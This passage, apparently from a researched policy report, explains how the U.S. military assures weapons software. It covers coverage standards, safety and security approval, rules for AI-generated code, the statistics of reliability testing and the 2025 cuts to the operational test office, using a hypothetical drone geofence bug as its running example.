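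Testers also write their tests from the requirements, not from the code. They then measure *coverage*, meaning how much of the code the tests ran. If some code never ran, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

The level determines how strict the measurement is. Take a simplified version of the release function:

```
if armed and approved:
    release()
```

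Suppose the programmer typed `or` instead of `and`. Four tests are possible:

| Armed | Approved | Correct result | Result with the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Release | Release |
| No | No | Hold | Hold |
| Yes | No | Hold | Release |
| No | Yes | Hold | Release |

At Level C, developers need *statement coverage*, meaning that the tests run every line. The first test does this, and the faulty program passes it. At Level B, they need *decision coverage*, meaning that the `if` comes out both true and false. The first two tests do this, and the faulty program passes both.

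At Level A they need *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), which means the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Comparing the first test with the third shows that `approved` matters, and comparing the first with the fourth shows that `armed` does. The faulty program fails the third and fourth tests because it releases the missile when it should hold.

MC/DC is popular partly because it requires few tests for the faults it finds. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 possible combinations, but testers can satisfy MC/DC with as few as 11 tests.

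MC/DC would not have caught the geofence fault, because that function makes one decision with one condition, and the engineer's tests at 9,000 and 20,000 metres already satisfied MC/DC. DO-178C covers overflow through a different objective, which requires reviewers to check the accuracy of the code's arithmetic. MC/DC also reveals little about neural networks, whose behavior depends more on learned numbers than on `if` statements.

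A supplement on formal methods, DO-333, lets developers replace many of the reviews and requirements-based tests with proofs. Airbus had already done this for some of the A380's software under the previous edition of the standard. Because a proof does not run the code, it cannot be used to measure test coverage. Developers who replace tests with proofs must instead show that the requirements are complete, that the proofs cover each of them, and that the program contains no unexplained code or unintended flows of data. They must still run some tests on the real computer.

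### The reform of 1994

The department once had its own detailed software standard, DOD-STD-2167A, issued in 1988. Contractors following it worked from requirements through design and coding to testing, with formal reviews along the way and a long list of documents to deliver. They complained that the paperwork was expensive and that the sequence made it hard to go back and change a requirement.

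In a June 1994 memorandum, Defense Secretary William Perry reversed the usual practice by directing program offices to specify the performance they wanted and let the contractor decide how to achieve it. Offices that needed a standard were to look for a commercial one, and they could require a military standard only as a last resort and with a waiver. Perry wanted access to commercial technology, which in electronics had moved ahead of what defense contractors offered, and he wanted to stop paying for requirements that only the military imposed.

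MIL-STD-498, the successor to 2167A, was nearly finished by then, and the department issued it that December under a waiver, as a stopgap. It dropped the fixed sequence, replaced the formal reviews with less formal joint ones, and let contractors keep information in their own tools instead of writing it up in set formats. In 1998 the department cancelled it too, in favor of IEEE/EIA 12207, a commercial standard that describes the processes for developing and maintaining software and leaves most of the detail to the buyer and seller.

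Program offices lost a ready-made list of documents they could require at fixed points. They could still ask for the same evidence, but had to know what to ask for and negotiate for it. 2167A had mostly governed how contractors worked and what they wrote down, so the reform did not remove a requirement to show that the software was safe or correct.

The Department of Defense made the same change to its safety standard, then partly reversed it. Its *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), known as MIL-STD-882D, had a foreword about applying "the tenets of acquisition reform", and it left out the detailed tasks that program offices had been able to write into contracts. In 2012 the department restored the tasks in 882E and added its software safety practices. According to the 2012 foreword, both government and industry had asked for the tasks back. So some of the companies that the reform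 was meant to relieve wanted the detail, probably because a contractor can price a defined task more easily than a general duty to be safe.

### Process and property

The National Research Council panel whose views on testing came up earlier also objected more broadly, in its 2007 report *Software for Dependable Systems*, that software standards certify the development process without showing that the software has the properties it needs. An inspector can confirm that the developers held the reviews, traced the requirements and reached the required coverage, but won't find in those records a statement of what the software will never do, or an explanation of why the evidence is enough to believe it.

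For example, a contractor could finish and document every index 1 task for the release function without ever stating the most important claim, that the drone never releases a missile without approval. Each analysis might be sound without anyone having checked whether together they support that claim.

Some evidence suggests that more process does not always produce better software. Engineers who ran static analysis on the C-130J transport's software for the UK Ministry of Defence found no clear difference in anomaly rates between code developed to Level A and Level B. The finding is not conclusive, because it covers only one aircraft and many anomalies are harmless. Civil aviation's good safety record suggests that more process does help, although the effect of the standard is hard to separate from that of cautious companies and regulators.

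The complaint also applies less well to 882E than to a pure checklist, because programs must feed the results of the required analysis into the risk assessment. The standard's appendix gives optional guidance on rating the defects they find, based on what the software might do. A defect that leads directly to a catastrophic accident is a High risk. The risk is Serious if one independent safeguard could still prevent the accident, Medium if there are two, and Low if there are three.

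### The assurance case and its critics

The panel's remedy was a form of assurance case, which it called a dependability case. Developers would start from the property itself.

For the drone, the top claim might be that it releases a missile only at a target that an operator approved within the last 30 seconds. Four smaller claims would support it:

- The software sends the release command only when it holds a valid approval. A proof or MC/DC tests could support this.
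- Only the operator's console can create a valid approval. The evidence would be an analysis of the radio link and attempts to forge a message.
- No electrical fault can release the missile, which hardware engineers would have to show.
- The target that the operator sees is the one that the missile will hit. This needs trials with real operators and sensors.

A reviewer can challenge any of these four claims or ask whether they are enough. They are not, because none covers an operator who withdraws approval after ten seconds. That gap would have been harder to see in a list of completed tasks.

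The main objection to a safety case is that the developers write it and want it to succeed. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, when they should look for ways it could kill someone. If the buyer hires its own experts to challenge the case, approval may depend on which side argues better. Checklists are crude but hard to dispute, because a contractor has either run the MC/DC tests or not.

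In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Contractors had recently completed a safety case for the type. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It left about 40% of the hazards open, and the people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was safe because of its long service record. The fault was in the fuel and hot-air systems, but a safety case for software could fail in the same way.

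Nimrod shows that the value of an assurance case depends on how well someone tries to refute it. It does not show that checklists would have done better, since inspectors can also tick boxes without looking. But a program office with no one to challenge its assurance case would be safer with a fixed list of tasks. For critical functions, it makes sense to require both, with the tasks as a minimum, and to have the developers record the strongest doubts they know of.

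### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Neither safety standard changed. The public record shows no revision, cancellation or general waiver of MIL-STD-882E in 2025 or 2026. GlobalSpec's catalog entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), still lists Change 1, from September 2023, as the current version. A mandatory supplement that the Department of the Air Force (2026) issued on May 1 still uses the standard's risk table. DO-178C is also still in use, and *The convergence of safety and security* (Thomas, 2026), written for a company that sells software tools, describes newer standards on cyberattacks as additions to it.

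Change 1 did not alter the software matrix, according to Hales's (2023) summary for an industry conference, *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*. The change was mainly meant to add civilian harm to the requirements that a program should identify, as part of a 2022 plan to reduce harm to civilians. That wording remains, but the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that the department had stopped funding the plan's data system and had lost or reassigned many of the plan's staff.

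The department has been preparing a larger revision since 2021. Federal policy favors private standards over government ones, so a Pentagon working group first looked for a replacement. It identified 31 candidates, found only one worth evaluating in full, and rejected it. Among other faults, that candidate had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require an official to accept a risk before people were exposed to it. By October 2024 the group had found 62 gaps in 882E and could still recommend revising, cancelling or replacing the standard, according to DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024). In 2023, a speaker at a conference of the NDIA, a defense-industry association, pointed out that the standard had no guidance on AI or machine learning. The department has not published the planned successor, 882F.

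Officials have changed some of the procedures around the standard. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum on anti-drone systems that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on September 28, 2026. The services may no longer repeat a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials must also grant interim approvals when testing suggests the risk is low or manageable. Reusing a good review loses little evidence, but for software it is hard to decide what counts as a material change, since an update of a few lines can introduce a fault like the geofence's.

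Since September 8, 2026, another, stricter rule has required developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified and review it about as rigorously as human-written code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function.

Units can also neglect safety practice while the rules stay the same. The Daily Beast's *Secret Memo Calls Out Pentagon Pete for Drone 'Mishaps'* relays a CBS News report on a memo by an Army explosives specialist. The specialist wrote it after a charge on a small drone went off while Special Forces soldiers were disconnecting it, injuring one. He or she blamed the department's rush to field drones and warned that "basic explosive safety principles are being ignored". The memo is one specialist's judgment, and it concerns explosives and wiring, not software.

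## Security approval for software on military networks

Safety engineers worry about what the drone might do by mistake, and security reviewers about what an attacker could make it do. Security reviewers also see far more software, because almost any program on a military network needs an authority to operate (ATO), including payroll systems and the laptop program a soldier uses to plan the drone's flights.

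The Federal Information Security Modernization Act requires every agency to protect its systems using standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's procedure for doing so is the Risk Management Framework. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, follows an imaginary program manager who has to take a commercial drone swarm through the framework.

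### What an approval involves

For the drone's planning laptop, the framework would have seven steps:

1. *Prepare*: the program finds an official with the authority to approve the system and learns what that official expects.
2. *Categorize*: it rates the harm an attacker could do by reading, altering or blocking the laptop's data.
3. *Select*: it picks security controls from NIST's catalog of more than 1,000, such as requiring a smart card to log in, encrypting the radio link and keeping a log of every user. Most military systems need several hundred.
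4. *Implement*: engineers put the controls in place.
5. *Assess*: an assessor checks them.
6. *Authorize*: the official decides whether to approve the system.
7. *Monitor*: the program watches for changes and new weaknesses.

Before the sixth step, the program submits a security plan, the assessor's report and a list of weaknesses it has not yet fixed, with dates for fixing them. The authorizing official weighs the remaining risk and either signs or refuses. A contractor may do the assessment, but only a government official may accept the risk.

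An official can sign an authorization to operate (ATO) for a system with known weaknesses, so an ATO shows that someone accepted the risk, not that the system is secure. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside the Pentagon's 2025 Cyber, Tech, Acquisition Reforms*, an official named Lamb says of Iron Bank, the department's store of scanned software components, "We put insecure software in production all the time." The scanner finds the problems, and officials approve the software with caveats.

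Carroll searched public and internal government records for how long approval usually takes and found no figures, either for the whole process or for any step. Air & Space Forces Magazine has reported that the department's process takes "months or years" and the Air Force's takes "weeks or months". One cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects found that some took up to 36 months, but those projects may not be typical.

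Much of the delay comes before anyone examines the software. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials, each responsible for one area such as aircraft or logistics. They use different forms, and no central directory lists them. In the firm's survey, more than half of the projects lost time waiting for logins to the websites they needed. Programs end up "shopping" for any official who will take them, which favors officials known for asking less.

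Contracts often make this worse. The Government Accountability Office found in 2021 that three of five weapons programs it reviewed had awarded contracts without specific cybersecurity requirements. Contractors learned what the approving official wanted only later, when it cost more to provide.

An approval also covers one combination of people, procedures and technology for one mission. If the Navy wants to use the Army's drone, it may have to start the approval process again. The department has a policy of *reciprocity*, under which one official accepts another's assessment. But in a July 2026 interview, the chief information officer (CIO), Kirsten Davies, acknowledged that approvals did not carry over between parts of the department (Graham 2026, *Seizing the digital advantage at DOD*).

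Authorizing officials have little reason to hurry because they are held responsible for breaches but not for delays. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because fixes for known faults were waiting for an authorization to operate (ATO). This is one person's belief about one case, but it shows why delay is also a safety problem.

### Why an ATO says little about the code

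NIST wrote its controls to suit any system, so they cover what a payroll system and a drone have in common, such as logins, logs, encryption, and backups. The correct behavior of the geofence function is specific to the drone, so a general catalog could not list it. Some controls call for developers to test their code, but an assessor could accept the four correct results from the broken geofence as evidence that the developers had met them.

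Rachel Bondi, a Navy cyber official, compares the process to inspecting a building to see whether it is "up to code", and calls much of it "check the box" work (Federal News Network's *NAVWAR cyber directorate's mission to secure, survive, comply* (2026)). Carroll says this is because assessors rarely know the software, the threats to it, the mission and the framework all at once; an assessor who doesn't know the software can still confirm that a document exists.

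Correctness matters for security as well as safety, because attackers often get in through ordinary programming faults. Someone who had stolen a planner's login could ask for a point 65,536 metres east, and the geofence would send the drone there even if every access control on the laptop was working perfectly. Davies made the general point to contractors in June, saying that "compliance does not equal security", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD CIO implores industry to put a greater focus on 'foundational cybersecurity'* (2026).

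### Approving the pipeline instead of each release

An approval based on a snapshot suits software that seldom changes, but a team that releases every week would spend most of its time waiting for new approvals. Under *continuous authorization*, officials instead approve the *software factory*, meaning the team, its tools and its working methods, along with the automated *pipeline* that every change must pass through.

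If the engineer corrects the geofence by storing the sum in 64 bits, the pipeline compiles the new version, runs the tests, applies a static analyzer and scans any borrowed components for known flaws. If the results meet thresholds that the authorizing official agreed to in advance, the team can deploy the new version, perhaps the same afternoon. Monitoring tools then check the running system, and the official can withdraw the approval if the team stops meeting its conditions.

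Factories also save work through *inheritance*. An application built for a platform that the government has already approved can use the platform's logins, firewalls and logging. Carroll reports that this can satisfy more than 80% of the required controls, so the team has to show only that it meets the controls specific to its own program.

The official no longer reviews individual releases, so the evidence is only as good as the checks in the pipeline. A pipeline that ran only the engineer's original tests would pass the broken geofence every time, while one with a static analyzer that blocks a release on any possible overflow would stop the function on its first run. So it matters which checks can block a release and who may waive them. Analyzers raise false alarms, and a team under pressure to ship will be tempted to turn the blocking off.

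Some Air Force teams have worked this way for years, but the approach has spread slowly. In April 2026 the Army was still testing its own process and nearly ready to use it, according to Federal News Network's *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026* (2026).

### Evidence that travels with the code

When the department buys a finished product it usually can't see the supplier's pipeline. It needs evidence that arrives with the software.

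NIST's Secure Software Development Framework lists good practices for suppliers, including protecting source code from tampering, checking it for weaknesses and fixing flaws that users report. In 2022 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies to obtain an *attestation*, a signed statement that the supplier follows practices drawn from the framework. Attestations are easy to collect, and a supplier that signs a false one takes a legal risk. But they have the same weakness as the process standards for safety. They describe how a company works, so a company could truthfully sign one and still ship the geofence with its overflow.

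The National Academies committee found that software built for the government was exempt. The reason was probably that an agency can supervise its own developers directly. But the exemption covered much of the code that most needs checking, because it has no commercial customers to find its faults.

In January 2026 the Office of Management and Budget withdrew the government-wide rule and left each agency to decide what evidence to ask for. Agencies can still use the attestation form.

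A *software bill of materials* lists the components inside a program, in a format that other programs can read. It is most useful when a flaw is found in a widely used component. In 2021 researchers found a severe flaw in Log4j, a component that records events, and many organizations had to check their systems one by one to find where they were running it. With a bill of materials for each product, they could have found it with a search. A bill of materials does not help find faults in code that the supplier wrote itself, such as the geofence.

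In July 2026 the department also eased a check on contractors' own networks by suspending the second phase of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. During a 60-day review, it kept self-assessments but dropped the planned requirement for outside certification (Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day 'reform' review*). Officials were still working through industry's comments in September (Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*).

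### Software Fast Track and the new construct

On April 24, 2025, Katie Arrington, then the department's acting CIO, signed the memo that created Software Fast Track, according to the Department of Defense's *Software Fast Track Initiative* (2025). Arrington wanted to make more software available to programs on the software acquisition pathway, the department's route for frequent releases, and planned to use AI tools to shorten the review.

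*Software Fast Track Initiative* (Carpenter, 2025), a set of department slides, shows the intended sequence, in which a supplier submits a body of evidence, an outside assessor examines it, the department approves the product, and continuous monitoring follows. This resembles the government's existing scheme for commercial cloud services, where one assessment can serve hundreds of agencies. In that scheme, the cloud company pays the assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient.

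Officials set a 90-day deadline for a framework and a plan, and asked industry for ideas in three requests for information. They received more than 400 responses, according to AFCEA's *SWFT Initiative Makes Progress, Collects Information From Industry*. Arrington published a summary of the responses in December 2025, well after the deadline (Collins, 2025, *SWFT Industry Feedback Highlight Challenges, Opportunities in Pentagon's Software Security Initiative*).

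In their responses, companies said that software bills of materials produce too much data to handle without automation, and the department began looking at a central clearinghouse for them. Older programs, some with code from the 1990s, would struggle to meet the verification standards for fast-track status (GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization*). The department may well have the least evidence about these older programs, and a scheme that works mainly for new cloud software does not fix that.

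Arrington had also promised to "blow up" the Risk Management Framework. In September 2025 the department announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* described as a replacement. The Department of War said the old framework had relied too much on static checklists and manual work.

The new construct has five phases, but the DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, the official diagram, matches each of them to steps of the old framework:

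| New phase | Old steps |
|---|---|
| Design | Prepare, categorize, select |
| Build | Implement |
| Test | Assess |
| Onboard | Authorize |
| Operations | Monitor |

The main change is in emphasis, and the diagram does not abolish the authorization to operate (ATO). It shows systems feeding data to monitoring tools from the build phase onward, penetration testing (hired experts trying to break in) for high-risk systems, and a watch officer who can disconnect a system that becomes dangerous.

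Despite its public announcements, the department had also not rewritten the underlying rule, Instruction 8510.01, which dates from July 2022 and applies the Risk Management Framework to military systems. CSIAC's *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart* lists no replacement up to August 2026. In June, Davies said to expect an overhaul of the framework and the ATO "later this year" (MeriTalk's *DOD CIO Signals More Enterprise Tech Deals Following $9.7B Dell Agreement*).

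### Instruction 8430.01

The Department of War issued a binding rule, Instruction 8430.01, *Accelerated Mission Software*, on September 8, 2026. It applies to nearly all of the department's software at any price, from commercial subscriptions to the code embedded in weapons. It excludes software funded as research or prototyping until that software moves into acquisition or operational use. Many AI products start as prototypes, so their developers may have to assemble the evidence late, when users are already asking for the product.

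Much of the text is about speed. Programs are to reuse existing software before writing their own, delegate decisions to the lowest practical level, and treat tests and security scans as continuous activities, "not final gates". Authorizing officials "will accept" standard evidence from approved platforms instead of repeating the assessment, which is a firmer order than the old policy of reciprocity.

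The same text also requires more evidence than the attestation rule did. All software on the department's networks must come with machine-readable evidence of its components, how it was built and its security. Each part of the department must produce static analysis, fuzzing results, penetration tests and code reviews. Static analysis or fuzzing alone would probably have caught the geofence fault. The text also covers software that contractors write for the department, which the federal attestation rule exempted.

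Even with automation, programs must plan periodic, independent government cyber tests to check the automated findings and look for ways an attacker could get in.

The instruction's section on AI covers models that write code. It treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" and holds developers accountable for it. Reviewers must look for logical errors, subtle bugs and security holes before the code joins the rest of the program. The instruction deals only briefly with the separate problem of whether a model inside a weapon does its own job well.

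The requirement also covers tests that AI writes. This is sensible, because a model that misses an overflow bug when it writes geofence code may miss it again when it writes the tests, and the faulty code will then pass.

The rule that a person must approve AI-generated changes covers security-critical functions as well as safety-critical ones. For other code, the instruction requires a review but does not specify that a person must do it, so a team could probably use another AI tool to do it. The instruction also does not define "safety-critical". Programs could use the criticality index in MIL-STD-882E, but the instruction does not direct them to.

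Human approval is weaker evidence than it sounds. The broken geofence code looks correct when read, so a tired reviewer could easily approve it, and AI tools give reviewers more code to read. The analyzer and the fuzzer are better at finding the fault. The main value of the approval may be that it makes a named person accountable for the change.

Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software, and include the record in the evidence package. If one version of a model turns out to write insecure code, the department could find the programs built or tested with it, much as it would use a software bill of materials to find programs that contain Log4j. The record need not show which lines the model wrote, so engineers might still have to search the whole program.

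Developers may not give non-public code to AI tools outside the department's own systems. Suppliers of approved tools must agree by contract not to train public models on the department's data.

How much all this adds in practice depends on decisions that the instruction leaves to others. The CIO still has to define the evidence formats on a separate website. Parts of the department can request exceptions through an online portal, but the instruction gives no criteria for granting them.

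### Whether faster approval means weaker evidence

A one-time review starts to go out of date as soon as the official signs. If researchers find a flaw in one of the drone's components a week later, the approval will still be valid. Continuous monitoring can catch the flaw, and a pipeline can send out a fix before an enemy uses it.

In *Continuous delivery, continuous advantage*, Bryon Kroger (2026) of the software contractor Rise8 imagines a fielded system with 100 vulnerabilities and a new build with 90. If officials reject the build as not secure enough, troops are left with the worse version. Kroger's company sells this kind of work, but the reasoning holds when the new build is the old one with ten flaws removed. Usually the build also contains new features, and new flaws that nobody has counted. The argument also doesn't help with a new system, which has no existing version to compare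 it with.

The argument against relying on monitoring is that it mostly detects known flaws and attacks already under way. A military system can go years without facing a serious enemy, so logs without alerts are poor evidence that it would withstand one. The geofence would give no warning until someone requested a point beyond 65 kilometres, and by then the drone would be on its way. A jammed drone may be unable to report anything.

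Monitoring also requires the department to know what it is running. Ryan McArthur, an official in the CIO's office, has said "I can't automate chaos" and complained of having to make decisions from "three-month-old Excel sheets" (MeriTalk's *Pentagon Seeks to Modernize IT Beyond Network Consolidation*).

Sharing evidence between programs carries a different risk. Suppose an assessor clears the geofence because another part of the drone discards every request beyond 30 kilometres, which makes the overflow harmless. A second program accepts that evidence and puts the same function in a longer-range drone without the filter, where the assessor's reason for clearing it no longer applies. Reciprocity is safe only if the evidence includes the assumptions behind it and someone checks them against the new system. The instruction requires shared evidence to list remaining risks and weaknesses, which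 is not quite the same as listing those assumptions.

As a compromise, Carroll proposes that the department publish a short list of critical controls that a system must meet before approval, and replace the rest of the checklist with constant attack testing by AI. Nuclear command systems and other high-risk missions would be excluded from automatic reuse of approvals. Carroll rejects an earlier Defense Innovation Board proposal to skip compliance checks before approval, because a fine cannot undo the loss of sensitive data.

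This division of labor is reasonable for security. Much of the old paperwork was weak evidence about the code, so cutting it need not do much harm, provided the automated analysis is running first. But an AI attacker looks for ways to break in, so it could miss a fault in the geofence that sends a drone out of bounds on an honest planner's request. Finding faults like that still depends on someone testing whether the software does what it is supposed to do.

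## Operational testing: what it can show, and the cuts to the test office

The Department of Defense tests a new weapon in two ways. In *developmental testing*, engineers look for faults and check the design against its requirements. In *operational testing*, ordinary troops use the system in conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange, and evaluators judge whether the troops can do their job with it.

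For the armed drone, developmental testers would measure how far its radio reaches, how long its battery lasts in the cold and whether it turns back at 10,000 metres. They would change one condition at a time and stop to repair whatever broke. Operational testers would give the drones to a platoon with the normal training and send out another unit to hide from the cameras and jam the radio. They would count how many targets the platoon found and hit, how often the drones broke down and how often tired soldiers misread the screen.

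Based on the results, evaluators call a system *effective* if a unit equipped with it can carry out its mission. They call it *suitable* if troops can keep it working, learn to use it and operate it safely, and *survivable* if it withstands attack, including cyberattack.

The National Academies describe operational testing as perhaps the only time before fielding that anyone examines all the systems working together. For example, a platoon's radios and drone could each pass developmental testing without anyone noticing that the radios drown out the drone's signal.

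Operational testing is unlikely to find the geofence's overflow, because no platoon on exercise would ask for a point 65 kilometres away. But it is a good way to discover that soldiers in a hurry enter the north coordinate before the east one, which a proof of the function would never reveal.

### The 1983 law

The services used to test their own weapons with little outside supervision. In 1983 the Senate voted 91 to 5 for an independent office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), traces that change to M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and to embarrassing test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. In 1986, after unrealistic tests of the Bradley fighting vehicle, Congress added *live-fire testing*, in which testers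 shoot at a real vehicle to see how well it would protect its crew.

The services still run the tests. The Director approves the plans, can send observers, and reports the results to the Secretary and Congress. *Title 10, §139* of the U.S. Code gives the Director access to the services' records and data. It also limits the Director to an advisory role in developmental testing, so that the office does not evaluate designs its own staff helped fix.

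The main restriction on production is in section 4171 of the same title. Under the U.S. Code as of November 12, 2026, a major program still "may not proceed beyond low-rate initial production" until it finishes its initial operational testing. Low-rate production is the early run that supplies weapons for testing and gets the factory working. The rule also applies to designated major subprograms and to elements of the ballistic missile defense system.

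*Title 10, §4171* of the U.S. Code has further rules to protect the tests. The Director decides how many units a major program must buy for testing. Contractor employees who worked on a system may not run its operational tests. Tests that consist only of computer modeling, simulation or document analysis do not count as operational tests.

The restriction on production requires a program to complete the test, but the weapon does not have to pass it, so the department can buy large numbers of a weapon that evaluators found ineffective. Low-rate production can also continue for years before testing is finished. According to *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (2026), the F-35 fighter program had produced more than 1,000 aircraft before the simulator it needed to finish its operational tests was ready. Schmidt and Guertin, both former Directors of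 the test office, wrote the paper with John Robert, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

### How many trials it takes

Suppose the drone completes a mission with probability R, and that each flight is independent of the others. The chance of n flights in a row without a failure is Rⁿ. If the drone were only as good as R, or worse, a long perfect run would be unlikely. So testers choose a level of confidence, C, and fly until Rⁿ has fallen to 1 − C. Solving for n gives the number of flights they need:

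n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Testers need 29 flights without a failure to show 90% reliability with 95% confidence, because ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) ≈ 28.4.

| Reliability to show | Flights needed without a failure, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Testers can estimate how many failure-free flights they need for 95% confidence by dividing 3 by the failure probability they will tolerate, because ln(0.05) is very close to −3. Each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, therefore requires ten times as many flights.

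The 95% means that a drone with only 90% reliability would have less than a 5% chance of completing 29 flights without a failure. It does not mean that a drone that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough.

A single failure raises the number of flights required from 29 to 46. A drone with 98% reliability, far more than the test requires, still has a 44% chance of failing at least once in 29 flights. So a contractor has to build a drone much more reliable than required to be confident of passing, or the program has to pay for more flights. When each missile costs millions of dollars, even 29 test shots are often too many.

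Testers can learn more from a small number of trials by using *design of experiments*, which means varying several conditions at once in a balanced way. Sixteen flights can cover every combination of day or night, jamming or none, hot or cold, and new or experienced operators. Eight flights have jamming and eight do not, and the other conditions are split the same way, so every flight helps to measure the effect of all four. This is an efficient way to discover that jamming ruins the drone, but 16 flights can't show 99% reliability, however the testers arrange them.

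For software that runs continuously, testers use a failure rate, λ, in failures per hour. The chance of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT), so they need about 3/λ hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ. To show that a flight controller fails no more than once in 1,000 hours on average, they must run it for about 3,000 hours without a failure, or about four months day and night.

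Civil aviation's usual target for a fault that would destroy an airliner is one failure in a billion hours. By the formula, testing to that target would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would cut that to 340 years.

In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and examined ways around it. One is to track how the failure rate falls as developers fix faults and extrapolate the curve, but they found that this also takes an impossible amount of testing. Another is to have several teams write the same program and have the versions vote on the output. If each version failed once in 1,000 hours and the failures were independent, the versions would almost never all fail together. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tried this with 27 versions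 of one program, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini came to the same conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Their rule of thumb was that if you know nothing else about a program and it has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 is only about even. They thought that adding other evidence, such as the quality of the developers' methods, could not close so large a gap.

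Operational testing can show that a drone finds its target nine times in ten, but not that its software will almost never release a missile without approval. The department has to rely on proof, code analysis and a separate physical switch for that second claim.

The formula also holds only if the trials resemble real use, and testers often lack the equipment to make them do so. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) notes that the Navy has no mobile target that accurately represents a diesel-electric submarine, so even a perfect run of torpedo trials against a substitute would not show how well the torpedo does against a real one. Recent programs for ships' electronic-warfare equipment had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated. Safety rules and fenced-off networks restrict other tests.

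### What an update does to old results

All of these numbers apply to one version of the software. An updated version has flown no trials, so a strict tester would start again from zero. A team that flies ten trials a day and releases new software every week gets 70 trials for each version. Even if none of them fails, they show a reliability of only about 96%, and the team would never show 99% on this schedule, no matter how many years it kept testing.

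In practice testers reuse old results, which is justified if certain assumptions hold. The most important is that the change cannot affect anything else. If the engineer fixes the geofence by storing the sum in 64 bits, and nothing outside the function uses the sum, the earlier trials of the camera and the missile release still count. But if the engineer also widens the coordinates in the message to the autopilot, an autopilot built for the old layout will read the wrong bytes as its destination. A kernel such as seL4 can stop one program from overwriting another's memory, which makes it much easier to argue that a change has no effects elsewhere. A program can still send a bad message to any program it is allowed to communicate with.

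Testers also have to assume that the fix did not add a new fault. They check this with *regression tests*, which rerun the old tests on the new version, but those cover only inputs that somebody has already thought to try.

Another assumption is that troops will use the new version the same way they used the old one. If an update doubles the drone's range, planners will send it to points farther away than any covered in earlier trials. Trials under last year's jamming also become much less useful once the enemy has a better jammer, even if the software hasn't changed.

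These assumptions are hardest to defend when many systems depend on one another. In Project Overmatch, the Navy used over-the-air updates to field a capability quickly, but Schmidt and Guertin report that checking whether it worked with everything else was complex and slow.

### What the tests have been finding

In fiscal 2025 the test office, DOT&E, approved 87 test plans and published 28 evaluations of individual systems. It rated 11 systems for effectiveness and found four (36%) effective. It rated 13 for suitability and found three (23%) suitable. Over the previous nine years, the shares had been 53% for effectiveness and 48% for suitability.

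These results do not show that weapons suddenly got worse. If the true rate of effective systems were still 53%, four or fewer out of 11 would be effective by chance about one year in five. The suitability result is harder to explain by chance, since a year that bad would occur about 6% of the time if the rate had not changed. The share of survivable systems rose from 30% to six of 12.

Over nine years, about half of the systems that reached operational testing, after years of developmental testing, could not fully do their job when troops operated them. Common faults included immature software, poor reliability, vulnerability to cyberattack and controls that were hard to use.

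The office rarely rejects what programs submit for approval. In 2025 it refused one test plan and one overall test strategy, both because the program had not provided the resources to validate its simulations. Of the 26 sets of tests it assessed, it called 16 adequate, six partly adequate and four inadequate. In some cases the services had fielded a system early without any operational testing.

### The May 2025 order

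On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. In the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that affected the department's ability to field the best systems quickly. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

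The memo left the office with 30 civilians, at most one of them a senior executive, and 15 military staff. Within seven days, officials had to send layoff notices to all the other civilians and end the contracts that supplied the office with outside staff. But the office issued six rounds of notices between June and October, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

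Press accounts put the cut at between about half and about three quarters, depending on whom reporters counted. A defense official told DefenseScoop that 94 people worked at the test office before the memo, 82 of them civilians. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted authorized civilian positions, including empty ones. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports how many of those positions were filled.

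| What is counted | Before | Under the memo | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian and military staff, per the defense official | 94 | 45 | 52% |
| Filled civilian positions | 106 | 30 | 72% |
| Authorized civilian positions | 126 | 30 | 76% |

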